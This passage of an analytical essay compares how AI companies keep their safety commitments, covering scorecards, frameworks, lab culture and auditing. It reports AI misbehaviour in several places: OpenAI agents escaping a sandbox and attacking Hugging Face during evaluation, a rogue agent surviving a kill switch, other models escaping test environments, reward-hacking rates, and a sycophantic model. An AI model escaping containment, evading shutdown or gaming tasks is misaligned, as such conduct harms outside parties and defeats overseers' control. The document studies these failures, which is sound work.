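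xAI did not break its safety framework by allowing this. The December version concentrated on the large-scale catastrophes defined in SB 53, so the worst known harm from an xAI product fell outside its main published safety promises. OpenAI's framework had a similar gap when GPT-4o flattered its users, but OpenAI then promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

By mid-February, six of xAI's twelve co-founders had left, including Ba. The Verge's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* quoted an anonymous former employee as saying "Safety is a dead org at xAI". According to Futurism's *Safety Last*, a second anonymous former employee said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as censorship.

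Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety", according to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026). The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that he had already attributed some of the departures to a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution". The nuclear safety panel would have agreed that safety is everyone's job, but it also wanted a separate safety unit.

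The former employees say Musk opposed safety measures, while Kim says he wanted proper testing and Ba ignored him. Musk may have treated limits on what Grok could say as censorship while supporting tests for biological weapons. Either way, he ran the company and employed Ba throughout, so he was responsible for the result.

### Meta's research group and its rules for chatbots

Meta founded its Fundamental AI Research group, FAIR, in 2013 under the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. Small teams worked on projects that might fail and published what they found. In May 2025, CNBC reported that the group had declined, relying partly on accounts from former employees. During the mass layoffs that began in late 2022, managers told FAIR's researchers to work more closely with product teams. ChatGPT then took Meta by surprise. From 2024 the product group, GenAI, took computing power and staff from FAIR, and many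 researchers moved there or left.

FAIR's head, Joelle Pineau, announced in April 2025 that she was leaving. Meta said its commitment to FAIR "remains strong", and her successor, Rob Fergus, called it "unwavering". That October Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, some of them at FAIR, and in November LeCun said he was leaving to start a company.

FAIR's decline mainly shows that Meta came to value open research less than products, since FAIR was not a safety team. But OpenAI's Superalignment team similarly lost the contest for computing power. OpenAI had promised that team 20 per cent, so journalists could ask whether it had delivered. Nobody can say exactly when Meta stopped honouring its "strong" commitment, because the company never put a number on it.

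In August 2025 Reuters revealed a Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages on what its chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was authentic and removed the passages after the reporter asked about them. A spokesman called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Two weeks later Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers.

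Several departments at Meta had apparently read and approved the document, although a mistake is still possible in one so long. It contained instructions that Meta's staff were supposed to follow, and outsiders rarely see such direct evidence of a company's values in practice. Meta corrected the instructions quickly once they became public, so it could have corrected them earlier.

### Meta's framework and the Muse delay

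Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It does not cover chatbots' conversations with children, or loss of control over a model, which xAI's framework does cover. Meta promised to stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe that safeguards could not prevent. If a model gave significant help towards a catastrophe without making it possible, Meta would not release the model until the company had reduced the risk.

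This promise to stop is clear and, unlike Anthropic's since 2026, does not depend on having a lead over rivals. But the word "uniquely" may have a similar effect, because Meta's model no longer enables anything unique if a competitor's model already provides the same dangerous help.

On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Zuckerberg disclosed that Meta had delayed a Muse model by several months for more safety testing and security reviews. He also said that Meta had not asked anyone else to go first, according to a Chinese report, 钛媒体's *Meta扎克伯格：当安全需要时，AI实验室可自行放缓研发*.

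According to Mint's *Zuckerberg's 'Safety' Jibe at Rivals OpenAI & Anthropic*, Zuckerberg mainly argued that a lab which thinks its model is unsafe should hold it back instead of waiting for an industry agreement. He thought every lab already had the duty and the incentive to "move at the pace required to train its models safely". He argued that people will stop using AI agents that ignore their intentions, so labs that neglect alignment will fall behind. Companies whose models cause harm also face serious legal and financial consequences.

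ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports two further proposals. Zuckerberg wanted labs to have a wide range of outside experts review their work, as he said Meta already did. He also suggested that other labs could guarantee to use most of their computing power to serve users rather than to improve their own systems. He said Meta already did this, and he considered it safer.

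The Muse delay, Anthropic's delay of Mythos and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra all support his claim that one company can slow down alone. His argument about incentives is weaker, because it works best when the customer is the one harmed. Grok did what its users wanted when it undressed strangers, and models that OpenAI was still testing attacked Hugging Face. Market pressure from users would not have protected the victims in either case. Lawsuits might deter some of this harm, but they come after it has happened, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

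### Whether promising more made a difference

All these companies faced strong competition, and the number of promises they made is a poor guide to how they behaved. Meta promised little but reports giving up months of sales for safety. Anthropic made the most promises and dropped its promise to pause as competition grew, though it also refused the Pentagon terms that xAI accepted. xAI and Google also removed specific limits.

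xAI nevertheless stands out. It released a leading model with no safety report at all, and it is not known to have held back a model or paused training as the other labs did. Its few promises may not be the reason. Musk controls xAI, and he has defended Grok's looser limits as a selling point. Companies that promise more may also have cared more about safety to begin with, or have hired more people who object when managers forget it. Kim's case suggests that even a weak reputation for caution can attract such people, though it could not protect him.

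Inconsistency is harder to detect when a company has made few promises. Anthropic's critics could compare two versions of its policy and see that a commitment to pause was missing, whereas Meta's critics needed a leaked rulebook to learn what its chatbots were allowed to say to children. Judging these companies only by their broken promises would therefore favour the ones that promised least. A fairer comparison also counts the harm their products did and what they gave up to prevent it. By that measure, the photographs altered to undress people count heavily against xAI, even though it had never clearly promised to prevent them.

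## How companies score when their commitments are checked

Several groups have compared AI companies by breaking their promises into small questions and applying the same questions to every company. The groups mostly agree on which companies lead, but their scores depend heavily on what each company chooses to publish.

### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. xAI is not among the sixteen.

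The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and label AI-generated sound and images. They also promised to publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and use AI to address society's greatest problems.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage in the original text. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the passage described. Leaks, journalism and outside analysis did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76 per cent. The whole group settled the rest.

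The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple came last with 13. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Membership earned them at most two out of 30 points, for sharing information, so it explains little of their lead.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. This is one of the more important commitments, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 per cent in their summary and 23 per cent in their results. The figures differ because Palantir, which does not develop frontier models, gets zero in the first and full marks by default in the second. Companies have good reason to keep quiet about their security, since details could help a thief,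 but at least one company published evidence on each of the three indicators.

Companies scored an average of 34 per cent for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. Secrecy is a poor excuse for a low score, because a reward attracts reports only if people know about it.

### How Anthropic got 80 per cent

Anthropic scored 24 out of 30 points. It got all 16 points for red-teaming, information sharing, rewards for reporting flaws, and public reports. It got two out of three for protecting model weights. It missed the point for limiting access to staff who need it, because its Responsible Scaling Policy described access controls without specifically saying they covered the weights. It got two out of four for research on risks to society, where the scorers found no evidence on privacy or on the powers of its trust and safety team. It got none of the three points for work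 on society's greatest problems.

Four of Anthropic's 24 points were for labelling AI-generated sound and images, and it got them by default because it makes no models that produce either. Without those four indicators, it would have 20 out of 26, or 77 per cent. Google also has 77 per cent, but it does make such models and earned its four points. Anthropic's lead over Google therefore comes from a commitment that did not apply to Anthropic.

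The scorers also had to decide which actions counted towards a commitment. No company earned the point for helping "citizens understand" AI. Anthropic's experiment with a constitution drawn from public input didn't qualify because it asked people for their views without teaching them about the technology.

Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was also doing the opposite. OpenAI got its point for advancing safety research because of its Preparedness Framework, although it had disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations. Reuters later revealed Meta's rules on chatbots' conversations with children, but an earlier report would not have changed the score because the scorers did not use leaked material.

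A low score can also mislead, because the companies never agreed to publish proof of what they had done, apart from the promise to report on their models. A zero means only that the scorers found no adequate public evidence. Some companies also disagreed with the scorers about what they had promised. Meta claimed that publishing documents about its models met the commitment to share information, but the scorers wanted information beyond what was already public. The scorers praised Anthropic for keeping a web page that lists what it has done on each of its commitments, though Anthropic chooses what to include.

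The researchers worked at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, not at the companies they scored. One also helped draft the EU's code of practice, work he describes as entirely unrelated, and another later went into government. They recommend making future commitments more precise and publicly checkable, which fits their results but would also make studies like theirs easier.

### Safety frameworks marked against nuclear power and aviation

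Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, and took the criteria from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

In the ideal framework behind these criteria, a company first lists the ways its models could cause harm, searches for dangers nobody has thought of yet, and works out how each might happen. It then states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. From this it derives pairs of measurable limits, so that if a model's capability reaches one level, its safeguards must reach another. If they cannot, the company pauses. The company also describes the safeguards in advance and specifies who makes decisions and who checks those decisions.

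Anthropic had the highest score, 34 per cent, and Cohere had the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most got almost nothing for looking for unknown dangers. Seven of the twelve got zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive in charge of risk.

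Stelling and colleagues accept that scores are low partly because the criteria come from these industries, which had decades to develop their methods. The companies have less excuse for not adopting each other's practices. A company that copied the best practice in any of the twelve frameworks for each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, which includes steps that need no scientific breakthrough, such as appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor. The best governance practices combined would score 75 per cent, while the median was 20 per cent.

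Three of the governance criteria concern culture: the leaders' commitment to managing risk, the company's risk culture, and its willingness to let staff speak up. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or lower on risk culture, so most had written next to nothing about it in their frameworks. Their staff may still take risk seriously, since a company could train people well without mentioning the training there.

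A company can also make a safety commitment and not follow it. xAI's promise to protect employees who report breaches is the kind of statement that would earn marks under a criterion on speaking up. If Devin Kim is right that xAI dismissed him for raising safety concerns, the company would earn those marks for a culture it did not have. Research on the values ordinary companies advertise gives the same reason for caution.

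SaferAI warns that documented commitments may not reflect practice, and that it checked whether commitments were present rather than how good they were. It also has an interest in the framework it used as the ideal, which comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, one of the evaluation's authors. But it published a quotation, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of its 780 scores, so companies can identify the specific judgements they dispute.

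### Seoul and the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Many of these frameworks exist because the companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish one by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. METR's list of published frameworks is the simplest way to see which of them have done so. In December 2025 it included ten of the original sixteen signatories, as well as Nvidia and the start-up Magic. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, were not on it.

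It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework. The signatories also promised to assess their models' risks and to be open about how they do so, but even when the facts of a case are known, it may be unclear whether a company kept these promises.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, Google's name for a system card. Within days, anyone with a free account could use it. Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, told TechCrunch that this was an experimental release, that Google had already tested the model's safety, and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a short card about three weeks after the launch. According to TIME, Google took more than a month to publish detailed information on the safety tests.

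That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter from the campaign group PauseAI UK that accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

Google can defend itself on the wording of the commitments. The Seoul commitments require "public transparency" but set no deadline for a report on a particular model. In the more specific White House commitments, companies promised reports on all significant new public releases of models more powerful than the existing frontier. Google had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as beating its rivals, so it could hardly argue that the model was too weak to count. But these commitments set no deadline either, and they don't specify whether an experimental release counts as a public release.

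Google's reading would make the promise almost worthless, because a company could let the public use a model without a safety report for as long as it chose to call the model experimental. Google defeated the purpose of its promise, even if it did not clearly break the text. xAI did worse with Grok 4 that summer, because its model card took even longer to appear and xAI had not called the launch experimental.

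A scorecard can easily miss this kind of failure. Wang and colleagues gave Google six out of seven points for public reporting, based on documents from 2024. If they had scored Gemini 2.5 Pro in early April 2025, Google would probably have lost several of those points, then regained most of them by June. Their method records whether a report exists on a given date, not whether it was published in time to be useful.

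### The AI Safety Index

The newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies less on companies' own documents. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators. It used published policies, news reports, the results of other organisations' safety tests and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, from A+ to F. Not every expert graded every area, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its grades in the six areas.

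The Future of Life Institute gave the five developers with the longest record of public promises these grades:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
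| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers called the industry's efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate". Existential safety means preparation for AI at least as capable as people, which the companies say they are trying to build.

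They also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the labs' voluntary system was starting to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. Anthropic kept first place despite removing its promise, because the other companies had done much the same and the index measures many other things.

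The institute examined culture more fully than the other two assessors did. One of its indicators covers whether employees can safely report concerns, based on leaders' behaviour, past incidents and outside evidence. Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the reviewers found that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways, which a study of the policy alone would have missed. The institute warns that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture, and it cannot verify most of what companies tell it.

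The index also penalises conduct that breaks no promise. Under a new indicator on military use, reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that the use had not crossed Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision. He may be right, since Anthropic had ruled out weapons that act without human control but had not ruled out all help with choosing targets. His answer will do little to satisfy people who think the company should have refused more.

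This edition is of limited use for judging the companies now because the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for it on 3 June 2026. The grades don't reflect the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's three breaches or anything the two companies did afterwards. In early December, the institute's home page still listed this edition and no newer one.

### Objections from the companies, and the assessors' interests

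Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, which announced the previous edition, Cumming (2025) called the participation of five companies a win for transparency. xAI has since stopped answering. Completing the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so companies get some credit just for cooperating with the institute.

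Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. One indicator measures whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by further training, which Mistral can hardly do when it releases models that anyone can download and modify. But releasing open models does not prevent a company from writing a safety framework. Mistral promised in Seoul to publish one, and the reviewers were still asking for it two years later. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey.

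The Future of Life Institute is an advocate as well as an assessor. Another indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company can reasonably reject that ban and still take great care, but it will lose marks for not endorsing the statement.

The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a group that OpenAI had subpoenaed less than a year before the grading. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how she graded OpenAI or whether her grade changed its result. Her influence was limited because there were seven reviewers, but OpenAI could fairly object to her inclusion. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, but his company xAI still received an F.

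The assessments also overlap, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence when assessing safety frameworks, although the institute's own reviewers gave the grades. Anthropic's lead in both is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the assessments were independent.

A different approach is to test the models themselves. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks of how AI agents behave, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 per cent of cases, two Claude models in 4.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Google's larger Gemini 4 models, however, were the best at resisting attackers'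 hidden instructions.

A company cannot improve these results by writing a better policy. But testing a finished model shows little about whether managers listened to warnings during its development, and a company can do well on one hazard and badly on another. Gray Swan also has potential conflicts of interest. It developed new benchmarks with Nvidia, although an Nvidia model did worst at resisting hidden instructions. Its co-founder, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of the committee that can stop OpenAI's releases. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes.

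## Does culture explain the record, and can it be changed?

Scorecards and benchmarks can show that a company falls short of its commitments, but not why. People who have worked at the labs offer three rival explanations: the companies' culture, pressure from competitors and investors, and a lack of rules that outsiders can enforce. The right remedy depends on which is correct. A new law will do little about bad habits that inspectors can't see, and companies may abandon good habits that make them fall behind competitors.

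### Three explanations

In October 2026, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in *The Atlantic*. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes his view that AI needs a humility that "isn't natural for people who have succeeded through their extreme confidence". Such people, he wrote, start with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. He thought the debate had to go deeper than specific rules or new laws. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees, arguing that people determined to game a rule will find a way.

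Steven Adler, another safety researcher, blamed competition after he left OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), he warned that the labs were taking a risky gamble with humanity's future. He argued that even if one lab wants to be careful, others can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everybody to go faster. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, said much the same in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). Investors add to the pressure. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as struggling to balance safety against the need to win over developers before the two companies went public. OpenAI had just told reporters that it began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, days before it released Astra.

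Andreas Kirsch, who resigned from DeepMind over its military work, summed up the third explanation in the phrase "Trust is not governance". Hassabis relied on the trust of Google's executives, which got him a hearing but gave nobody outside Google the power to hold the company to its promise on weapons. Turner calls DeepMind "an experiment in responsible corporate governance" that finally failed. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* makes a similar complaint about governments, which keep publishing principles for AI but pay much less attention to the institutions that would have to test systems, share information and respond to incidents.

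### What would tell them apart

If culture is the main cause, companies that face the same pressure under the same law should behave differently, and some of their worst lapses should occur where caution would have required little sacrifice. If competition is the main cause, companies with different cultures should loosen their promises at about the same time, as their rivals catch up. If weak rules are the main cause, conduct should improve when a binding rule takes effect, even if the managers and the market stay the same.

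The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" in early 2026 was close to a natural experiment, because it put several companies under similar pressure within a few months. Anthropic refused, while Google, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted, according to Fortune (2026). One commenter on *Why I left Google DeepMind* concluded that DeepMind had given in to pressure while Anthropic had acted on its ethics. Another attributed Anthropic's refusal to its legal structure, which gives independent trustees a say over the company.

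Anthropic's legal structure probably doesn't explain its refusal. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, with a nonprofit that appoints its directors, and it signed within hours. Nor did Anthropic's trustees stop the company from dropping its promise to pause. The convictions of the founders and the staff they hired explain the refusal better, so this case favours the cultural explanation. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Google had antitrust cases and a large government business to worry about.

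Culture is a much worse explanation for what happened to the promises to pause. Anthropic dropped its promise in the same week that it was defying the Pentagon, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped theirs too. Because the four companies are so different, a shared pressure is the more likely cause, and Anthropic named competition among its reasons.

But competition can't account for lapses that gained a company almost nothing. OpenAI could have stopped one evaluation on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert, without falling behind its rivals. Google could have deleted a lifetime ban on criticism from its contracts without falling behind either, and xAI could have published a safety report with Grok 4 without losing much. Habit and inattention seem to have mattered more in these cases. Competition may still have shaped the habits, because when speed has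 worked for a company for years, people there stop noticing that they are choosing it. OpenAI's executives reportedly cited the launch schedule when two employees warned them about poor monitoring.

The strongest evidence that rules work is that Anthropic complied when the government ordered it to suspend its newest models in June 2026, even though it lost nearly three weeks of business. California's SB 53 has had a more mixed effect, because it requires large developers to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves. Six months after the law took effect, xAI removed the two numerical limits from its framework. Binding rules change what companies do, but companies that choose their own standard can respond by making it vaguer.

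Culture therefore best explains how the labs handled warnings, and competition is the best explanation for their retreat from burdensome promises. They faced few consequences for either failure because the rules are weak, and the companies have helped to keep them weak. Wiblin points out in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that under the bill Anthropic privately circulated in 2026, an order to halt a dangerous model would have expired after 45 days, and the government would then have had to prove its whole case again.

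### What Robinson saw at OpenAI

Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, which made him one of its longest-serving employees. He led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports on 12 frontier launches. Because he wrote much of the company's safety rules, he has unusual authority when he says they are not enough, but he also shares some responsibility for what they left out.

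His most striking evidence is that, as far as he knew, he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience making aircraft fly safely, running nuclear reactors without meltdowns, or helping the financial system grow without collapsing. OpenAI is large enough that he could have missed a few such people, and he can't show that they would have prevented any particular accident. But a company's hiring reveals its priorities, and since he wrote OpenAI's safety reports, he would have been an obvious person for such specialists to meet. thezvi writes that, to his knowledge, Anthropic and Google do not hire them either.

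Robinson also cited the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He compared the labs with nuclear plants and busy airports, which have several layers of protection so that one human error does not cause a disaster. He wrote that the labs work with "far less redundancy and rigor", although an irreversible loss of control would do far more harm than any meltdown.

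He proposed that AI companies rely more on safety expertise from other fields. He also said that before anyone builds systems significantly more capable than today's, researchers need new science to ensure that such models "will make safe choices when we aren't looking".

These proposals deal with different problems. An engineer from a nuclear plant could improve how a lab isolates its test computers, handles alarms and decides who may shut something down. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, suggested a similar approach that autumn. The Journal's *This week's snazzy AI event in the RDS* quotes him as writing "We must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start". None of this would make a model stay within its limits without containment. Robinson said on a podcast that alignment is a science problem rather than an engineering problem, because "we don't know how". If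 he is right, a better culture can't supply the missing knowledge and can only make a company willing to wait for it. His second proposal would in effect require every lab to wait.

OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and monitoring its models in real time to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. It said it pauses training or holds back models "when we need to slow down", and by October it had done both. But Robinson's complaint was that OpenAI reacts to problems instead of preventing them, and the reply did not address his point about expertise.

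Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, conceded far more than the company did. He called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct" and said that practices suited to the models of a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents. He described Robinson as a sober colleague who had not arrived with fixed opinions about existential risk. Achiam had strong reasons to play the criticism down, since he had a senior job at OpenAI and a large financial stake in it.

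Mowshowitz thinks the critique does not go far enough. He would gladly accept Robinson's two proposals, but he says the industry needed such a culture six months ago and will need more in another six months. He thinks ordinary safety engineering will not contain a system much more intelligent than the people who designed the safeguards. He finds Anthropic's culture much better, especially among its technical staff, but still inadequate. He reports that some Anthropic employees expect to muddle through because they think they are better at operations than their rivals, which is close to the overconfidence Robinson described at OpenAI.

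Whether Mowshowitz is right depends on how fast AI advances and how well researchers understand it by then, and no study of culture can settle either question. His argument does not make Robinson's first proposal less valuable in the meantime. The escapes of 2026 involved misconfigured networks and slow responses to alarms, problems that safety engineers know how to reduce.

### The dispute over iterative deployment

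Robinson mainly criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's policy of step-by-step release. According to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*, he objected that the method allows failures by design, and that each failure can do more damage as models become more capable.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, responded that he regretted helping to spread the idea. He thought it had perhaps made sense briefly in the era of GPT-3, a model from 2020. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon told him not to regret it, because iterative deployment had been "a massive success". Roon argued that if AI had now become too dangerous to scale up much further, the industry would have learnt this through iterative deployment.

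Brundage then narrowed his claim, saying he regretted "giving license to sloppiness". He wrote that the problem comes when a company ships a product with flaws it already knows about, in a way that speeds up shipping but not learning. He did not object to getting some experience of real use, since developers can't learn everything in advance.

His distinction fits the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 well. OpenAI's testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, so the company could have investigated without exposing the public to it. Much of what OpenAI learned from the episode was that it should have listened to its testers.

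The Hugging Face attack is a poor example for either side. Roon's argument would require OpenAI to have learned of the danger by deploying a product, but the agents escaped during an internal evaluation, which a ban on early releases would not have prevented. The failure came from a wider habit of carrying on until something goes wrong, which can develop as easily in a laboratory as in a product team.

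The aviation and nuclear industries also learnt much of what they know about safety from accidents, which somewhat weakens Robinson's comparison. Airlines became safe over decades as investigators studied one crash after another. Robinson's answer is that the worst outcome with AI might be irreversible and leave nobody able to learn from it. This is a good reason to avoid trial and error with the most dangerous capabilities, but a weaker reason to avoid it when adjusting a chatbot's tone.

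### Why nobody can simply install a safety culture

The sociologist Susan Silbey gave an influential warning about this kind of reform in "Taming Prometheus" (2009), a review of research on safety and culture. She argued that culture emerges from what people do together every day, so managers can't impose it and expect a predictable result. She found that many managers and engineers instead treat culture as a set of attitudes that causes accidents or as something an organisation can design, and she rejected both views.

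Silbey also objected that talk of safety culture tends to focus on individuals' attitudes, often those of the people with the least authority, and to leave out conflicts of interest and inequalities of power. At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, some employees had the right attitude and gave the right warnings but lacked the power to stop the work, so training everyone to care more would not have helped them.

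Culture can't explain an accident if the accident is the only evidence that the culture was bad. The explanation needs separate evidence, such as Robinson's observation about hiring, or a record of who objected and what managers did next.

Even so, cultures change. If shared assumptions grow out of repeated success, as Edgar Schein thought, a lab should begin with conduct rather than attitudes. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for responding to alarms, introduced in August 2026, is one such step. If engineers stop a few expensive runs and their managers thank them, stopping will come to seem normal. But engineers will soon disregard the written rule if the first person to stop a run over a false alarm suffers for it.

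Robinson doubted that anyone in his position could make such a change. According to Tom's Hardware, he said he should have stayed and fought for it, but that the pace of work made this nearly impossible.

### What aviation and nuclear power had besides culture

Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power work under legal controls that AI companies mostly do not face. Airlines and reactor operators need a government licence, which officials can suspend. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant, so they see ordinary working days as well as the weeks before an approval.

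Both industries also collect reports of near misses. Since 1976 NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation generally escape a penalty, and the whole industry can study the anonymised reports. The AI industry has no comparable system. OpenAI's staff saw models reach the internet from their sandbox in late May 2026, and the public learnt of it three months later. Under a scheme like aviation's, other labs, including Anthropic, whose models had been escaping from their test environments, might have heard in time to check their own.

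Liability gives companies a financial reason to be careful. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, cited it when he dismissed Dario Amodei's call to slow down as a "distraction". He said that labs with unsafe experiments should shut down, and that companies already face civil and criminal liability for rogue agents. Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train these models, so a slowdown would cost it money. The nuclear industry's history shows that ordinary liability has limits. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress capped nuclear companies' liability because no insurer would cover a full catastrophe. The current law makes every American reactor operator contribute if an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's insurance. That gives each company a reason to worry about the least careful operator, and AI companies have no such arrangement.

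After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear operators had reason to watch one another, because a second accident might have turned the public against all of them. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant. The example gives some support to the idea that an industry can police itself, but electricity companies often had regional monopolies, so they could share methods without losing customers. Under a similar scheme, AI labs would be showing their methods to direct competitors.

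Regulators do not guarantee safety either. The Federal Aviation Administration had strong rules on paper, but it depended on Boeing for information and expertise, and had delegated much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. A government office for AI would depend on companies even more, because most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

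In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis proposed a body that would fall between self-regulation and a government agency. It would be modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under government supervision, and independent members would hold a majority on its board. Labs would at first voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release, to be tested for deception and for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

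An industry body could pay enough to attract experts, and a compulsory test would reduce the advantage of cutting corners. But a test before release can't prevent accidents during development. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still evaluating them, so the proposed body would also have needed access to the training and evaluation runs.

### Auditors who stay

Continuous outside auditing is meant to fill this gap. An auditor who visits only before a launch sees what the company has prepared, whereas one who stays can notice an alarm that nobody answered or a safety team whose requests for computing power are repeatedly denied. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) therefore recommends that auditors examine governance records and interview staff.

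METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence so far that deep access produces information outsiders could not otherwise get. It also shows the weakness of voluntary arrangements, since Anthropic kept much of the evidence from readers and can end METR's access.

A two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much these terms matter. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two colleagues published it in 2013 as "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors". Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors became much more truthful, and the factories cut their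 pollution.

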